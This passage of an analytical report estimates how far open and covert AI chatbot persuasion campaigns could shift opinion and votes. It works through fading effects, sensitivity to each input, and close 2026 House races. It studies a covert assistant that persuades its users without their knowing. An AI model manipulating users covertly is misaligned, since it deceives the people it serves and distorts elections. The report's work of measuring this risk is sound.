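With a half-life of four weeks, half of the effect is left four weeks after the campaign ends and an eighth after twelve weeks. For a half-life of h weeks, the share left after w weeks is 2^(−w/h).

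Effects also fade during a long campaign. If the conversations are a week apart, the share of the distance closed, x, changes with each one according to

new x = Sλ + (1 − Sλ) × 0.84x,

where 0.84 is the share of an effect that survives a week. At 10% coverage, ten weekly conversations then close 8% of the distance instead of 15%. The covert effect needs no such correction, because the researchers measured it at the end of the eight weeks.

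The table shows the percentage of the distance closed in each case.

| Campaign | If nothing fades | Four-week half-life: at the end | 4 weeks later | 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, 10% coverage, one conversation | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Open, 10% coverage, ten conversations | 15 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Open, 1% coverage, one conversation | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Open, 1% coverage, three conversations | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
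| Open, 1% coverage, ten conversations | 1.6 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Covert, everyone uses the assistant | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covert, 10% use it | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Covert, 4% use it | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The half-life comes from the experiment's test on social media and mental health, so it may not fit other topics. In an earlier experiment on immigration, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points on a five-point scale after five weeks. That is a half-life of about six weeks, which would leave a quarter of the effect after twelve weeks instead of an eighth.

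### Changing one input at a time

The next table starts from the open campaign with 10% coverage and ten weekly conversations, which has closed 4.0% of the distance by an election four weeks later. Each row changes only one input.

| Input | New value | Distance closed four weeks after the campaign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1% of people | 0.4 |
| | everyone | 27 |
| Influence of the people contacted | half the average | 2.1 |
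| | twice the average | 7.6 |
| Effect of repeated conversations | λ halves each time | 0.4 |
| | only the first has an effect | 0.2 |
| Forgetting | half-life of 2 weeks | 1.3 |
| | half-life of 15 weeks | 10 |
| | none | 15 |

Coverage changes the answer most because it can range from the reply rate of a text campaign to the whole population. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise cite evidence that exposure to digital content varies far more than the persuasive effect of each exposure. λ has no separate row because the calculation uses only the product Sλ, as in Lemma 1 of Zhuang and colleagues. Halving λ in every conversation therefore gives 2.1%, the same as halving people's influence.

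The largest reduction comes if only the first conversation has an effect. That effect is 13 weeks old on election day, and 0.2% of the distance remains closed. A campaign that knew this would hold a single conversation in its last week and get 0.8%. Increasing the number of rounds therefore adds very little unless later conversations also persuade people, even though it looks like the easiest input to increase.

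Forgetting matters more the earlier the campaign ends. If it ends twelve weeks before an election, a half-life of 15 weeks would leave 57% of the effect on election day, while a half-life of two weeks would leave less than 2%. The 15-week half-life fits the ten-month follow-up better than the one-month results.

### How well each input is known

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shift from one open conversation | 0.49 points | Measured for UBI, with paid participants |
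| Shift from eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.05 points | Measured, but barely distinguishable from zero |
| Starting distance | 3 points | Assumed; the baseline data allow 2.4 to 3.7 |
| Coverage | 1% or 10% | About 1% measured in text campaigns; 10% assumed |
| Half-life | 4 weeks | Measured on another topic, with a large error |
| Influence of the people contacted | average | Assumed; never measured for people who talk to an AI |
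| λ in later conversations on the same issue | same as in the first | Assumed; never measured in an experiment that varied the number of conversations |
| Weight friends give to the new opinion | same as for any other | Assumed; never measured for opinions that came from an AI |

*Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of repeated conversations in which each participant discussed one topic (climate change, anxiety about mathematics or health misinformation) with the same language model over four weeks. It could show whether opinions keep moving from week to week. But participants were randomly assigned to one of four models, not to different numbers of conversations, so the data can't directly show the effect of an additional conversation.

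The last row of the table could invalidate the whole estimate, because the long-run effect is close to zero if the people contacted don't share their new opinion.

### From average opinion to votes

An average opinion doesn't determine a vote share. A vote changes only when someone crosses the line between supporting a proposal and not supporting it. If everyone is far from that line, a shift of half a point may change no votes at all, while in a population crowded around the line a much smaller shift may change many. For a small shift, the change in the vote share is roughly

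shift × share of people per point of the scale near the line.

In the experiment, the open conversation moved opinion by 0.49 points and raised support for the advocated side of a $1,500-a-month UBI by 21 percentage points, which gives a second factor of 43 percentage points per point of opinion. The standard deviation was about 1.36 points, so a bell-shaped distribution with the line through its middle would give a lower factor of 29. The factor would be lower still in a polarised population with few people near the middle.

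With a starting distance of 3 points, closing 1% of the distance moves opinion by 0.03 points, and therefore the vote by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points. The open campaign with 10% coverage and ten conversations would gain 3.5 to 5.2 percentage points in an election four weeks later. A single conversation with 1% of voters would gain 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on the day and half as much four weeks later.

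A campaign's gain in votes may also fade faster than its effect on average opinion. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, 57% of the average shift remained after five weeks. On the college tuition question, the gain in support fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, or 38% of the original. People who had only just moved into support may have been the first to go back. But the average also covers two other questions, where the shift may simply have faded less.

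### When a small shift decides an election

A gain of a tenth of a percentage point is far too small for an ordinary poll to detect, but it can decide a close race. In November 2026, Democrat Jake Johnson won Minnesota's 1st Congressional District by 317 votes out of about 325,000, according to Inquisitr's *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects* (2026). *Morning Digest* (Nir and Singer, 2026) reports that a recount confirmed the margin. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 159 voters, or about one in 2,000, could have reversed the result.

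If a campaign for the losing side had texted all 325,000 voters and got the same reply rate as in Wisconsin, it would have had about 3,000 conversations. To change 159 votes, those conversations would have needed an effect of about 5 percentage points on election day, a quarter of the effect measured for UBI. Conversations held four weeks before the election would have needed an immediate effect of about 11 percentage points, and those held twelve weeks before would have needed about 43, twice the measured effect.

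Votes for a candidate are probably harder to change than views on UBI. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, conversations moved the two candidates' voters by at most about 4 points on a 100-point scale. That is about 0.16 points on a five-point scale, a third of the shift on UBI. If votes changed in the same proportion, the effect would be at most about 7 percentage points, just enough to reverse a result as close as Minnesota's if the conversations happened right before the election. Even this estimate is probably too high for committed party voters, who are far from the line between the candidates.

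The covert assistant's estimated effect of 1 percentage point would also have been enough if about 5% of the district's voters had used it, but the uncertainty range for that effect includes zero.

Few races are this close. Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election* counts six of the 435 US House races in 2024 with margins below 1% and another 32 between 1% and 5%. A campaign that has to start weeks ahead can't know exactly which races will be this close, so it would have to pay for conversations in many districts where they make no difference.

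A text campaign of this kind could not overturn a slightly larger margin. In Texas's 2nd Congressional District, the Republican candidate won in 2026 by 5,581 votes out of 283,915, or just under 2%, according to the unofficial count in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*. Reversing that result would have required 2,791 voters to switch candidates. At Wisconsin's reply rate, texting everyone who voted would have produced about 2,600 conversations, too few even if every one had changed a vote.
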